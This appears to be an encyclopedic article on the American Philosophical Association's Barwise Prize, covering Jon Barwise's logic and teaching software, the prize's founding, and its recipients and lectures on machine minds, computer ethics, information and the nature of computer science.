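# The Barwise Prize of the American Philosophical Association: history, recipients and lectures

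## Jon Barwise and the founding of the prize, up to 2002

The American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body of philosophers in the United States, awards the K. Jon Barwise Prize to people who have done important work over many years on subjects that connect philosophy with computing. These subjects include logic software for undergraduates and the question of whether a machine could have a mind. The prize is named in memory of Jon Barwise (1942–2000), an American logician who spent much of his career on the theory of information and on computer programs for teaching logic. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher of science at Stanford University, received the first prize in 2002.

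The prize has had 24 recipients. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) lists the recipients up to 2018, with no award in 2012. The APA announced the two most recent, Dana Scott and Shannon Vallor, together in *APA Announces Fall 2025 Prize Winners* (2025).

| Year | Recipient | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Patrick Suppes | Stanford University |
| 2003 | Daniel Dennett | Tufts University |
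| 2004 | Deborah G. Johnson | University of Virginia |
| 2005 | Hubert Dreyfus | University of California, Berkeley |
| 2006 | James H. Moor | Dartmouth College |
| 2007 | David Chalmers | Australian National University |
| 2008 | Terrell Ward Bynum | Southern Connecticut State University |
| 2009 | Luciano Floridi | University of Hertfordshire |
| 2010 | Jaakko Hintikka | Boston University |
| 2011 | Douglas R. Hofstadter | Indiana University |
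| 2012 | No award | – |
| 2013 | Colin Allen | Indiana University |
| 2014 | Helen Nissenbaum | New York University |
| 2015 | William J. Rapaport | University at Buffalo |
| 2016 | Edward N. Zalta | Stanford University |
| 2017 | B. Jack Copeland | University of Canterbury |
| 2018 | Gualtiero Piccinini | University of Missouri–St. Louis |
| 2019 | Margaret Boden | University of Sussex |
| 2020 | Aaron Sloman | University of Birmingham |
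| 2021 | Ben Goertzel | SingularityNET |
| 2022 | John Etchemendy | Stanford University |
| 2023 | Gabriele Gramelsberger | RWTH Aachen University |
| 2024 | Oron Shagrir | Hebrew University of Jerusalem |
| 2025 | Dana S. Scott | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2026 | Shannon Vallor | Edinburgh Futures Institute |

### Barwise's work

Barwise was born in Independence, Missouri. He studied mathematics and philosophy at Yale and received his doctorate in mathematics from Stanford in 1967. He taught at Yale and the University of Wisconsin, then returned to Stanford in 1983 to help found the Center for the Study of Language and Information. In 1990 he moved to Indiana University, where he held simultaneous appointments in philosophy, mathematics, computer science, cognitive science and linguistics. He died of cancer in March 2000, aged 57.

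Barwise's early work was in pure mathematical logic, chiefly model theory and higher recursion theory. Model theory studies how the sentences of a formal language relate to the mathematical structures that make them true. Recursion theory studies which functions a step-by-step procedure can compute, and higher recursion theory extends that idea from whole numbers to infinite objects. He later turned to ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* traces the use of situations in that field to a paper he published in 1981. Two years later, he and the philosopher John Perry published the book *Situations and Attitudes*.

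For Barwise and Perry, a situation is a limited part of the world, such as what is going on in one railway carriage during one minute. Logicians had usually tested a sentence against a complete world, but Barwise and Perry tied it to situations. Perry (1998), in *Semantics, situation*, explains the idea with the sentence "I am sitting next to David". Its meaning is a relation between two types of situation. In the first, a person A utters the sentence and uses the name "David" for a person B. In the second, A is sitting next to B. Suppose Ruth says the sentence on a train and Tom says it at a concert. The relation is the same both times, so the sentence has one meaning, but Ruth's utterance carries information about Ruth and Tom's about Tom. The theory therefore copes well with tense and words like "I", whose reference shifts with the speaker and the occasion.

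Barwise and the Stanford philosopher John Etchemendy applied the same idea to an ancient puzzle in *The Liar* (1987). If "this sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. On their preferred account, every such statement is about a particular situation. The liar's statement is false, but the fact of its falsity lies outside that situation, so no contradiction arises.

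Barwise was interested in information in general, of which language was only one case. In their 2001 memorial resolution for Indiana University, J. Michael Dunn and Brian Cantwell Smith described the theme of his whole career as "how to understand the semantic content of information, independent of form". A sentence, a map and a computer record can all carry the information that a bridge is closed, and Barwise wanted one mathematical theory of what they have in common.

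The teaching software grew out of this interest. *Report on OpenProof Day 2009* (Angelides 2009) recounts its history, drawing on a Stanford workshop at which Etchemendy spoke. In the late 1980s he and Barwise set out to show that reasoning with diagrams could be as rigorous as reasoning in first-order logic, the standard formal language of names, predicates, "every" and "some". They devised what they called heterogeneous systems, in which a proof can use diagrams as well as sentences, and they wanted students to work with them. Turing's World came out in 1986 and Tarski's World in 1987. Hyperproof, which combined diagrams and formulas in the same proof, came out in 1994. The textbook *Language, Proof and Logic* came out in 1999, but its title page says 2000 because both men liked the idea of a book for the new millennium.

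The textbook comes with Tarski's World, a program that displays a board with cubes, tetrahedra and dodecahedra of various sizes. The student writes a formula about them, and the program reports whether it is true of that board. A beginner who finds bare symbols hard can look at the blocks and see why a formula is false. Students also use the companion programs Boole, to build truth tables, and Fitch, to construct formal proofs and have them checked. They submit their answers to the Grade Grinder, a marking service that returns comments at any hour.

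The service also produced a large record of the mistakes people make in logic. Richard Cox, a researcher on the project, analyzed it with colleagues and presented the results at the same workshop. On one exercise of twenty translations from English into first-order logic, 4,912 students had made 46,200 submissions, 59 percent of them incorrect. The error rate was 43 percent for "if a is a tetrahedron, then it is in front of d" and 66 percent for "c is to the right of a, provided it is small". The researchers attributed the difference to word order, because the condition in the second sentence comes last in English but first in the formula. "Only if" had the highest error rate, about 75 percent. "S only if P" makes P a necessary condition of S, so the correct formula is S → P, but students often write P → S. Few logic teachers had previously had more than anecdotes about such errors, and findings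 like these let the developers write better automatic feedback.

### How the prize came about

The APA's Committee on Philosophy and Computers set up the prize. According to the committee's newsletter, *Philosophy and Computers* (American Philosophical Association, 2018), its original task was to collect and share information about the use of computers in the profession, in instruction, research, writing and publication, and to make recommendations to the association's board. In a talk summarized in *Notes From the HaPoC 8 Conference* (Zurowski, Stéphanou and Gschwendtner, 2026), Robin Hill of the University of Wyoming recalled how the committee grew from word-processing support into a forum for philosophical reflection on computing. By 2018, when the APA was already planning to close the committee, its chair and vice-chair judged the original charge "badly out of date".

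The prize dates from the middle of that change, and its founding statement, which IACAP reproduces, has something of both stages. The stated purpose was to credit philosophers for lifelong efforts and to encourage work on the "computational turn", meaning the spread of computing into philosophy both as a tool and as a subject. The committee gave four examples of areas it would look at:

- teaching philosophy with the help of computers
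- doing philosophical research with them
- philosophical questions about artificial intelligence
- computer ethics, the study of moral questions raised by how people build and use computers

The first two are close to the committee's original business. The other two go well past it.

In explaining why it chose Barwise's name, the committee wrote that his life's work "exemplifies a concern with research and teaching". It also mentioned courseware and curriculum changes, but not situation semantics or model theory, the work that had made him famous among logicians. The committee saw him as a model of the kind of philosopher it hoped to reward, one whose research was used in the classroom.

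IACAP is usually credited with proposing the prize, which began in 2002, although the association ratified its constitution only in 2004. The conferences from which IACAP grew explain the apparent discrepancy. According to IACAP's *History*, they began with philosophers who wrote teaching programs and compared notes at a workshop in Toledo in 1984 and at an APA panel on logic software in 1985. In March 1986 these philosophers held the first Computing and Philosophy (CAP) conference at Cleveland State University. The series moved from campus to campus before settling at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh after 1992. It also gained a steering committee, which later began turning it into an association.

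That association was using its name well before it had a constitution. IACAP's *CAP 2001 at Carnegie Mellon* lists an August 2001 session in which Anthony Beavers of the University of Evansville introduced "the IACAP" to the conference. Robert Cavalier, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon who had run the CAP conferences since 1988, became chair of the APA committee in July 2000 and president of IACAP in 2002, as Carnegie Mellon News' *H&SS Honors Philosophy's Robert Cavalier for "Striking Generosity" and "Innovation"* reported that year. So the "IACAP" behind the proposal was most probably the circle of CAP organizers around Cavalier, two years or more before their association formally existed. Cavalier connected that circle to the APA committee, but whether he drafted the proposal is less certain.

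The CAP conference of August 2000, held five months after Barwise's death, included a memorial for him and a session with the APA committee. IACAP's *CAP 2000 at Carnegie Mellon University* preserves the program. Dana Scott, who had taught Barwise, was one of the keynote speakers and would receive the prize himself a quarter of a century later.

Two other awards are easy to confuse with the Barwise Prize. IACAP has given its own honor for senior scholars, the Covey Award, since 2009. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, whose first faculty director was Barwise, began giving the Barwise Award for Distinguished Contributions to Symbolic Systems in 2001, for contributions to that program only.

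### The rules

The committee on philosophy and computers chose the recipient through 2020. Its last choice was Sloman, whose award the APA announced in *Aaron Sloman Awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize* (2020), about five weeks before the committee was due to close.

It is less clear whether a recipient had to belong to the APA. The founding statement doesn't require membership and refers only to "those within our profession". By January 2016, the association's website described the prize as one for contributions "by an APA member". The University at Buffalo's *Rapaport receives APA's Barwise Prize Award* (2016) quotes this phrase, and Daily Nous' *Piccinini Wins Barwise Prize*, on the award for 2018, also uses it, but the APA's own notice of that award omits it. Membership was therefore a published condition for at least part of the prize's history.

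The winner receives a plaque. In return, according to the American Philosophical Association's *Gualtiero Piccinini has won the 2018 Barwise Prize*, the winner gives a keynote talk at a computing and philosophy conference and another talk at the yearly meeting of the APA's Eastern, Central or Pacific division. These talks are the Barwise lectures, and the committee's newsletter printed several of them.

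### The first award: Patrick Suppes

As chair of the APA committee, Cavalier presented the first prize at the CAP conference at Carnegie Mellon in August 2002. Richard Scheines, a Carnegie Mellon philosopher who built online courses in causal reasoning, gave the appreciation. Suppes then delivered the conference's Herbert A. Simon Lecture, "A Retrospective on Instructional Computing", on 9 August, according to IACAP's *CAP 2002 at Carnegie Mellon*.

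Suppes was eighty and had worked on logic, probability, physics and psychology. He was also a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patrick Suppes dies at 92; pioneered use of computers in classrooms* (2014). His work on computer-assisted instruction began in January 1963, when he and the psychologist Richard Atkinson started a research program at Stanford with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Late that year they demonstrated their first course, which taught elementary mathematical logic, as Suppes recalled in *The Historical Path from Research and Development to Operational Use of CAI*.

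Logic suited the machines of the time because a computer can check a proof without understanding it. Suppose line 1 of an exercise reads "if P, then Q" and line 2 reads "P". The student names a rule of inference and the lines it applies to, and the computer either writes "Q" on line 3 or rejects the step. The computer needs no stored model answer because it accepts any sequence of correct steps that reaches the conclusion. Fitch, a program in Barwise and Etchemendy's package, works on the same principle.

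By 1968 the Stanford group was running six programs, which Suppes (1969), in *Computer-Assisted Instruction*, surveyed:

| Program | Students |
|---|---|
| Drill and practice in mathematics | Elementary school |
| Tutorial in mathematics | Grade 2 |
| Tutorial in reading | Grade 1 |
| Tutorial in logic and algebra | Grades 5 to 8 |
| Tutorial in Russian | University |
| Audio lessons in computer-generated speech | At home, with the telephone as terminal |

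In drill and practice, the teacher still taught the lesson. The computer set each child exercises on it, marked every answer immediately and adjusted the difficulty to the child's results, which one adult with thirty pupils could hardly do. A tutorial program also took over the explaining from the teacher.

In the 1970s, Suppes extended the logic course to undergraduates with a program he named VALID. IACAP credits VALID and the articles about it with first stimulating interest in an annual conference on computing and philosophy (CAP), so the organizers of CAP gave their first Barwise Prize to the person whose example had brought them together. Suppes was still directing online courses for gifted schoolchildren around 2006, with about 4,000 part-time students enrolled worldwide, according to Suppes and Allen in *Addressing Diversity in (e-)Learning*.

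Suppes had already written about the lecture's subject. In *Instructional Computers*, he compared the computer with five earlier innovations in education: written records, libraries, printing, mass schooling and testing. He also discussed the social questions it raised, including whether teaching by machine would fit instruction to the individual or standardize it. As early as 1971, in *Computer-assisted Instruction at Stanford*, he proposed to forecast the next decade's classroom technology from the previous decade's research, though he admitted he was not certain how far the method could be trusted.

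Much of the rest of the 2002 program was also about teaching, with sessions on logic by distance learning and on software for critical thinking. But Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, spoke on "Information and Knowledge", and Gualtiero Piccinini, a year before he received his doctorate from Pittsburgh, gave a paper on "Computing Mechanisms". Floridi received the prize in 2009, and Piccinini received it in 2018 for work on the subject of his 2002 paper, what it takes for a physical system to compute.

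## Recipients and lectures, 2003–2011: machine minds, machine ethics and information

Suppes had used computers to teach philosophy, while most of the nine recipients after him studied computers or information itself. Hubert Dreyfus, Daniel Dennett, David Chalmers and Douglas Hofstadter wrote about whether a machine could think. Deborah Johnson, James Moor and Terrell Bynum helped to found computer ethics. Luciano Floridi set out to make information its own field of philosophy. Jaakko Hintikka was a logician whose work on knowledge had uses in computer science.

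### Whether a machine can have a mind

Dreyfus, the 2005 recipient, was the best-known philosophical critic of artificial intelligence. His book *What Computers Can't Do* came out in 1972, when most researchers hoped to build intelligence by writing down facts and rules for a program to follow. Dreyfus argued that this could not reproduce everyday skill, because every rule needs further rules to determine when it applies. For example, the right distance to stand from someone in conversation changes if the room is noisy or the other person has a cold, and those exceptions have exceptions of their own. In his view, people manage because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people, so they notice what matters in a situation without having to search for it.

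Dreyfus took this view from phenomenology, the tradition of Husserl and Heidegger that starts from lived experience. Few people in computing knew that tradition in the early 1980s. In an interview published in 2008 in the newsletter of INSEIT, a society for ethics and information technology, the information ethicist Rafael Capurro recalled Dreyfus as one of a handful of people who saw a connection between phenomenology and computing.

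The rule-based programs of the 1970s ran into the trouble Dreyfus described, and the systems that overtook them learn from examples. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks avoid the problem with rules, but he expected them to need something like a human body and human needs before they could generalize as people do. Large language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text alone, so his objection to rules has held up better than his prediction about bodies.

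Chalmers (2023), the 2007 recipient, took up the same issue in the APA's *2023 Eastern Division Presidential Address*. He argued that a being with no senses could still think, so a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it cannot think.

Chalmers's best-known claim about machines is that any system organized like a conscious brain, down to the fine detail, has the same experiences, whatever it is made of. He argued for this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person goes on behaving normally and reporting vivid colors. If the experience were fading, a fully rational person would be completely wrong about what they were experiencing, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. The argument covers only machines that closely copy the brain's organization,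 so it leaves open whether a system with a quite different design, such as a chatbot, is conscious.

By 2009 he was also lecturing on the "singularity", the supposed point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Rationally Speaking (2009), a skeptical philosophy blog, reported that he extrapolated from the growth of computing power, and complained that he read too much science fiction. The version he published in 2010 depends instead on the claim that if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to design a better one, and so on.

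Dennett, who won in 2003, had a much less demanding test for minds. He held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but in practice the player asks what a sensible opponent who wanted to win would do. Dennett thought that no hidden fact beyond this decides whether the computer "really" wants to win. Dreyfus could accept that the prediction works and still deny that the machine understands anything.

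Hofstadter, the 2011 recipient, is a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and edited a collection on the mind, *The Mind's I*, with Dennett. His central claim is that thinking consists of making analogies. In his 2006 lecture *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, according to the University of Illinois notice, he argued that every concept grows out of analogies accumulated since childhood, and that thinking is the work of many competing, unconscious analogy-makers. In the abstract of a talk in the MIT Media Lab's *Language, Cognition, and Computation Seminar Series*, he added that analogy in this sense has very little to do with reasoning as people usually understand it.

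Hofstadter's research group built programs to test the idea. One of them, Copycat, solved puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to?" The obvious rule, to replace the last letter with its successor, fails because *z* has none. A person may see that *xyz* mirrors *abc* at the other end of the alphabet and answer *wyz*. Hofstadter wanted programs that could reinterpret a problem in this way. He long doubted that statistical training on huge amounts of text would produce understanding, but in 2023 he said that the new language models had shaken some of his core beliefs.

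### Moor's lecture on robot ethics

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, won the prize in 2006, two decades after he gave computer ethics its standard definition. *What is Computer Ethics?* (Moor, 1985) described the field as the study of the nature and social impact of computers, and the forming and justifying of policies for their ethical use. He thought computers needed their own field because people can program them to do almost any task they can describe in logical steps, so computers keep creating situations for which nobody has a policy. Much of what computers do is also hard to see. In one of his examples, an airline reservation program favored one company's flights, a bias that a travel agent might never notice.

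His Barwise lecture turned from the conduct of people to that of machines. The newsletter printed it in spring 2007. The text itself does not mention the prize, but later references to the issue identify it as the lecture. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, defended the idea that robots might one day make good ethical decisions, at least in limited situations, and might act *from* ethical principles as well as in accordance with them. By "robot" he meant software as well as hardware. He distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which he had first set out in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006):

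| Kind of agent | What makes it one | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended this | A computerized watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safeguards for fixed situations | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict | No existing machine in 2007; a future disaster-relief robot that decides whom to help first |
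| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about things) | No machine; a normal adult human |

A machine can also be unethical in these senses. A home computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam has what Moor calls a built-in vice. A computer with the millennium bug, which made it read the year 2000 as earlier than 1999, was harmless until the date changed.

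Moor thought research should aim at explicit agents, since implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents might never exist. He proposed judging an explicit agent by evidence, one area of decisions at a time. People could compare its choices with human judgments or ask it to justify them. Adopting Dennett's intentional stance, an observer would treat the robot as having certain ethical beliefs and a desire to do right, then check whether its decisions and reasons were good. Moor added that the observer need not suppose the robot believes or desires anything in the way people do.

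Moor thought that even a competent robot should not decide everything. A robot might correctly identify what a woman ought to eat for dinner, and she could still reasonably want to choose for herself. But he thought the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was so poorly run that a machine able to track supplies and needs might have distributed aid more fairly.

Moor spent most of the lecture's second half answering objections. One was that robots lack consciousness, and he replied that a chess program lacks it too and still plays chess. Another was that they lack free will. He replied that people need it to resist temptation, and engineers could build robots that aren't tempted. He granted that no algorithm settles every ethical question, but said people manage without one and a robot might use whatever procedure they use. He thought a robot without feelings might learn about human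 needs by inference. On the question of blame, he said people could hold a faulty robot causally responsible and repair it. He considered the lack of common sense the most serious objection, because ethical decisions often depend on it.

That was a fair description of the machines of 2007. Language models now discuss unfamiliar moral problems in ordinary words and give reasons for their answers, so researchers can carry out the test Moor proposed. But a model can produce a persuasive justification that doesn't match how it reached its decision, so good reasons are weaker evidence of competence than he supposed.

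### Whether computers are moral agents

Johnson, the 2004 recipient, rejected the label of agent for computers altogether in a 2006 article, "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents". On the traditional account of action, a person's mental state causes behavior that affects somebody. Johnson divided this account into five conditions and argued that computers meet all of them except the intention to act. In a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she called intending "the locus of freedom", because it explains how two agents with the same beliefs and desires can act differently.

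She considered computers moral entities, rather than morally neutral, in the sense that they are part of human action. Suppose a hospital's automatic pump gives a patient a fatal dose. A falling rock can also kill, but nobody made the rock to do anything, whereas designers built their purposes into the pump and a nurse put it to use. Johnson would therefore judge the designer, the pump and the nurse together, as parts of one action.

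Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders had reached the opposite conclusion in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They called a system an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A pump that monitors patients and revises its own dosing rules would qualify even without a mind, but one that follows a fixed schedule would not. They also separated accountability from responsibility. If the first pump harms a patient, it is accountable as the source of the harm, and people can modify, disconnect or delete it, but it makes no sense to blame it as one would blame a nurse.

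Part of this dispute is about the word "agent". Both sides agree that the pump has no intentions and that somebody should fix it, but they disagree about whether moral agency depends on what goes on inside a system or on what an observer can see it do. Floridi and Sanders say the answer always depends on a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. A patient sees the pump adapt, but an engineer who can read the code may see it only executing a fixed program. Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller replied in 2008 that this settles little, since people choose the level, and some choices hide the humans behind the machine. Floridi and Sanders worried instead that if only humans can be agents, people may overlook harms that no individual intended or could have foreseen.

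Moor's chess comparison doesn't settle the matter either. A program needs no freedom to make a good chess move, but Johnson claims that moral action does require freedom. Moor's more modest proposal, to test how well machines make ethical decisions, can go ahead whichever side is right about agency. Later writers have proposed other conditions for moral agency. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, required a physical body, adaptive learning, empathy in action and a direction toward the good.

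### Floridi's philosophy of information

The APA gave Floridi the 2009 prize for his research on the philosophy of information. He traced the idea for the field to the summer of 1998. According to Floridi (2010), he gave a talk at King's College London six months later on whether there should be such a field, and published an essay defining it in 2002. He also gave the 2001 Herbert A. Simon Lecture at Carnegie Mellon, and Suppes spoke in the same series a year later. The published version of Floridi's lecture, *Open Problems in the Philosophy of Information*, lists eighteen problems, modelled on the list that the mathematician David Hilbert drew up in 1900. They begin with what information is and go on to meaning, intelligence, nature and values.

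Floridi's main tool was the level of abstraction, which he borrowed from computer science. In one of his examples, a taster records a wine's aroma, sweetness and color, while a buyer records its producer, vintage and price. Both descriptions can be accurate, and neither is the definitive one. He held that a philosophical question has no clear answer until the person asking it states the level of abstraction.

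He applied the rule to the theory that the universe is a giant digital computer. In the abstract of "Against Digital Ontology", reproduced on his blog The Philosophy of Information (2009), he argued that "digital" and "analogue" are ways in which an observer presents reality at some level of abstraction, so neither word describes reality in itself. He held that people can know only the structure of the world, and in that sense he was willing to call reality informational. The philosopher John Searle attacked this side of Floridi's work in a 2014 review of his book *The Fourth Revolution*, arguing that information exists only for conscious observers and so cannot be what the world is made of. Floridi replied in *The New York Review of Books* that December, and The Informational Turn (2015) links to the exchange.

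### Whether information must be true

Floridi defined semantic information, the kind that tells somebody something, as data that are well-formed, meaningful and true. For example, a station departure board might read "10:15 Leeds, platform 4". The entry is well-formed because it follows the board's format, and meaningful because passengers know what the parts stand for. If the train leaves from platform 6, however, the entry is false, and on Floridi's definition it is misinformation, which is not a kind of information. The truth condition applies only to data that make factual claims. The Oxford Internet Institute's *ISI Samuel Lazerow Memorial Lecture 2007* (2007) also mentions information that resembles a recipe, which is neither true nor false.

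The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 2004 that information can be false. People often speak of false information, and they act on it. A passenger who believes the faulty board walks to platform 4 for the same reason as one who believes a correct board. The station's computer stores and transmits the false entry in the same way as the true ones. Gualtiero Piccinini, a later recipient of the prize, and Andrea Scarantino made a similar objection in 2010, in the special issue on Floridi's work to which Floridi was replying.

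Floridi had two main answers. The first, in a 2005 article, was the comparison with the passport. The word "false" sometimes means that something isn't what it is called, as with a false friend. But a false statement is still a statement, so the comparison helps him only if information is more like a passport than a statement, which is the point in dispute.

The second answer comes from the mathematics of information. One long-standing principle holds that a statement carries more information the less probable it is. "It will rain in London this month" tells a listener very little, and "it will snow there in July" would tell them a lot. The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the content of a statement *s* as

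cont(*s*) = 1 − P(*s*),

where P(*s*) is its probability. A contradiction such as "it is raining and it is not raining" has probability 0, so its content is 1, the highest possible. It would be the most informative statement anyone could make. In the abstract of a talk, The Informational Turn's *Grasping Semantic Information*, Floridi named this inverse relation between information and probability as one of three standard accounts that fail to capture what people mean by information. If information must be true, contradictions carry none and the paradox disappears. The argument is good as far as contradictions go, but a theory could exclude them and still count ordinary falsehoods, like the entry for platform 4, as information.

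Floridi also needed truth for his account of knowledge. According to the abstract of his article on the "network theory of account", also on his blog, semantic information becomes knowledge when it belongs to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it. A passenger who merely reads "platform 4" has information, while a controller who can also explain why the train is there and how the board received the entry has knowledge. Since nobody can know something false, an account of knowledge must require truth, and Floridi makes it a condition on information itself. His critics can instead make it a separate condition on knowledge and keep the everyday use of the word "information".

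Hintikka, the Finnish logician who received the prize in 2010, had built the connection between knowledge and truth into a formal system. His career took him from Helsinki to Stanford, Florida State and then Boston University, according to the University of Helsinki's *Jaakko Hintikka*. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) he proposed that a person knows something if it holds in every possible situation compatible with what they know. Someone who has seen the corrected board can rule out every situation in which the train leaves from platform 4. The actual situation is always among those that remain, so whatever a person knows is true. Beliefs can still be false, because the believer may have ruled out the actual situation. Computer scientists later used this logic to work out what each machine in a network can know from the messages it has received.

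### Bynum, and the awards of 2008 and 2009

Bynum, of Southern Connecticut State University, edited the 1985 journal issue in which Moor's definition of computer ethics appeared. He traced the field back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics and was writing about the social effects of automatic machines by around 1950. Bynum compared Wiener with Floridi in a London talk on 11 December 2009. The abstract, in The Informational Turn's *Two Philosophers of the Information Age* (2009), describes humans as "exquisitely complex information objects" and suggests that many computerized devices are much more like people than one might think, a conclusion Johnson would have resisted.

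Floridi's lecture came later the same month. He announced in The Philosophy of Information's *APA Barwise Prize* that he would give it at the APA's Eastern Division meeting in New York in December, but his notice gives no title. The program of the International Association for Environmental Philosophy (2009), which met alongside the division on 27 and 28 December, places the meeting at the New York Marriott Marquis. Floridi was then president of IACAP, the association that had proposed the prize, according to a profile in The Reasoner (2009).

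Bynum probably won the prize in 2008, the year before Floridi, although Floridi's notice lists earlier winners only up to Chalmers in 2007. IACAP's *The Covey Award*, a page that also covers the Barwise Prize, gives Bynum for 2008 and Floridi for 2009, and a biography of Bynum in Millennium Magazine also dates his award to 2008. The Logic List's *Luciano Floridi receives APA Barwise Prize in Philosophy and Computing* repeats the shorter list and ends with the address of the APA's prize page. The list in Floridi's notice probably came from a page that the APA had not yet updated. Dates from these years can also differ by one year. Chalmers, for instance, dates his own prize to 2008.

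IACAP's list gives no lecture titles for any of the nine. Of the lectures from this period, only Moor's has a clearly identified printed text. Information about the others may be in the programs of the divisional meetings and back issues of the newsletter.

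## Recipients and lectures, 2012–2020: what computation is

The APA gave no Barwise Prize in 2012, and there is no public explanation. IACAP lists the year only as "no award given". This is unlikely to be an error, because the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Gualtiero Piccinini honored with K. Jon Barwise Prize for work in philosophy* (2019) calls the 2018 winner the sixteenth recipient, which is correct only if one year since 2002 had no winner.

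Eight people received the prize from 2013 to 2020. Several of them worked on the question of what computation is, which most earlier winners had not focused on.

### Allen and Nissenbaum

Colin Allen, the 2013 recipient, is a philosopher of animal minds and artificial intelligence who was then at Indiana University. In *Moral Machines* (2009), he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach compared two ways to build a machine that takes ethical considerations into account. In a top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory, such as a list of duties, and the machine computes what the theory requires in each case. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples and feedback, somewhat as a child does.

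A patient with dementia might ask a care robot where her dead husband is. A robot with one rule against lying and another against causing distress has no good answer. One trained on the conduct of experienced nurses may respond well, but nobody can identify the principle it followed. Allen and Wallach expected a workable machine to need both rules and training.

Helen Nissenbaum of New York University won the prize in 2014, according to Daily Nous' *More APA Prize Announcements* (November 2014). She is best known for her theory of privacy as "contextual integrity". She argued that people mostly care whether information flows appropriately, and that each social setting has its own norms for this. Her theory differs from the common view of privacy as secrecy or as control over facts about oneself. Describing a flow means specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about,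 the kind of information and the terms on which it passes.

For example, a patient tells her doctor that she has epilepsy. If the doctor tells a specialist in confidence, the disclosure follows the norms of medicine. If the doctor tells her employer, the fact and the sender are the same but the recipient is wrong, so the doctor has violated her privacy. The theory also explains why people object when a company combines scattered records into a profile, even if every record is public. One difficulty is that existing norms can be bad, so Nissenbaum allowed people to challenge a norm by asking whether it serves the purposes of its setting, such as health in medicine.

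### Rapaport on computer science

William Rapaport, the 2015 recipient, trained as a philosopher and became a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. His Barwise lecture is the only one from these years with a clearly identified printed text. The American Philosophical Association's newsletter published it in spring 2017 as "What Is Computer Science?"

The date of Rapaport's talk is uncertain. The newsletter's editor and the committee's chair both placed it at the Eastern Division meeting in Washington in January 2016, where the University at Buffalo reported that he received the award. But Rapaport thanked two colleagues for their comments at the 2017 session where he presented the material. He probably received the prize in 2016 and lectured a year later.

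Rapaport saw practical reasons for his question. A university has to decide whether computer science belongs with the sciences or with engineering, and what a first course should teach. One of his deans even predicted that the subject would dissolve, with its engineers returning to electrical engineering, its theorists to mathematics and Rapaport himself to philosophy. He went through more than a dozen proposed definitions, most of them from prominent computer scientists. The main ones were:

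| Computer science is … | Proposed by | Objection that Rapaport raised or reported |
|---|---|---|
| the study of computers | Allen Newell, Alan Perlis, Herbert Simon | It also studies algorithms, as the three conceded by widening their definition |
| the study of algorithms | Donald Knuth | Knuth thought people need computers to study algorithms properly, so his subject is much the same |
| the study of information | Jon Barwise, Peter Denning, Juris Hartmanis | "Information" has several meanings, and without a definition it is a vague word for data |
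| a natural science of procedures | Stuart Shapiro | It may give computers too small a role |
| engineering | Frederick Brooks | Computer scientists also discover laws, such as the limits of what machines can compute |
| the study of complexity | Edsger Dijkstra, on one historian's reading | Physics, mathematics and philosophy study complexity too |
| a way of thinking | Jeannette Wing | Computation also occurs in nature, where nobody is thinking about it |
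| artificial intelligence | Hartmanis, among others | This is one case of a wider question, what can be computed |

He even considered whether computation is a kind of magic, since programmers, like wizards, make things happen by using words in an arcane language. But an algorithm specifies every step that leads to its result, while nobody can explain how a spell causes its effect.

Brooks had argued that a scientist builds in order to study, while an engineer studies in order to build. Rapaport thought computer science did both. He adapted a line from Kant to say that computers and programs can do nothing without each other: "Computers without programs are empty; programs without computers are blind." He traced the two halves of the subject to separate histories, one from Babylonian mathematics to modern logic and the other from ancient Greek mechanisms to the iPhone.

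Rapaport's own answer was that computer science is a family of topics linked by five questions: what can be computed, what can be computed efficiently, practically and physically, and what should be computed. Computer scientists also have to show how in each case. His colleagues once argued about whether a program could schedule final exams with no clashes and in rooms of the right size, which some thought trivial and others impossible. In principle a computer can do it by trying every timetable, so the task is computable. But nobody has found a method guaranteed to stay fast as the number of exams grows, so it may not be efficiently computable. In practice the university can settle for a program that finds a good enough timetable. The program must also run on a real machine with limited memory and time. Whether a program should make a decision at all is a moral question, and it is more pressing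 for self-driving cars than for exams.

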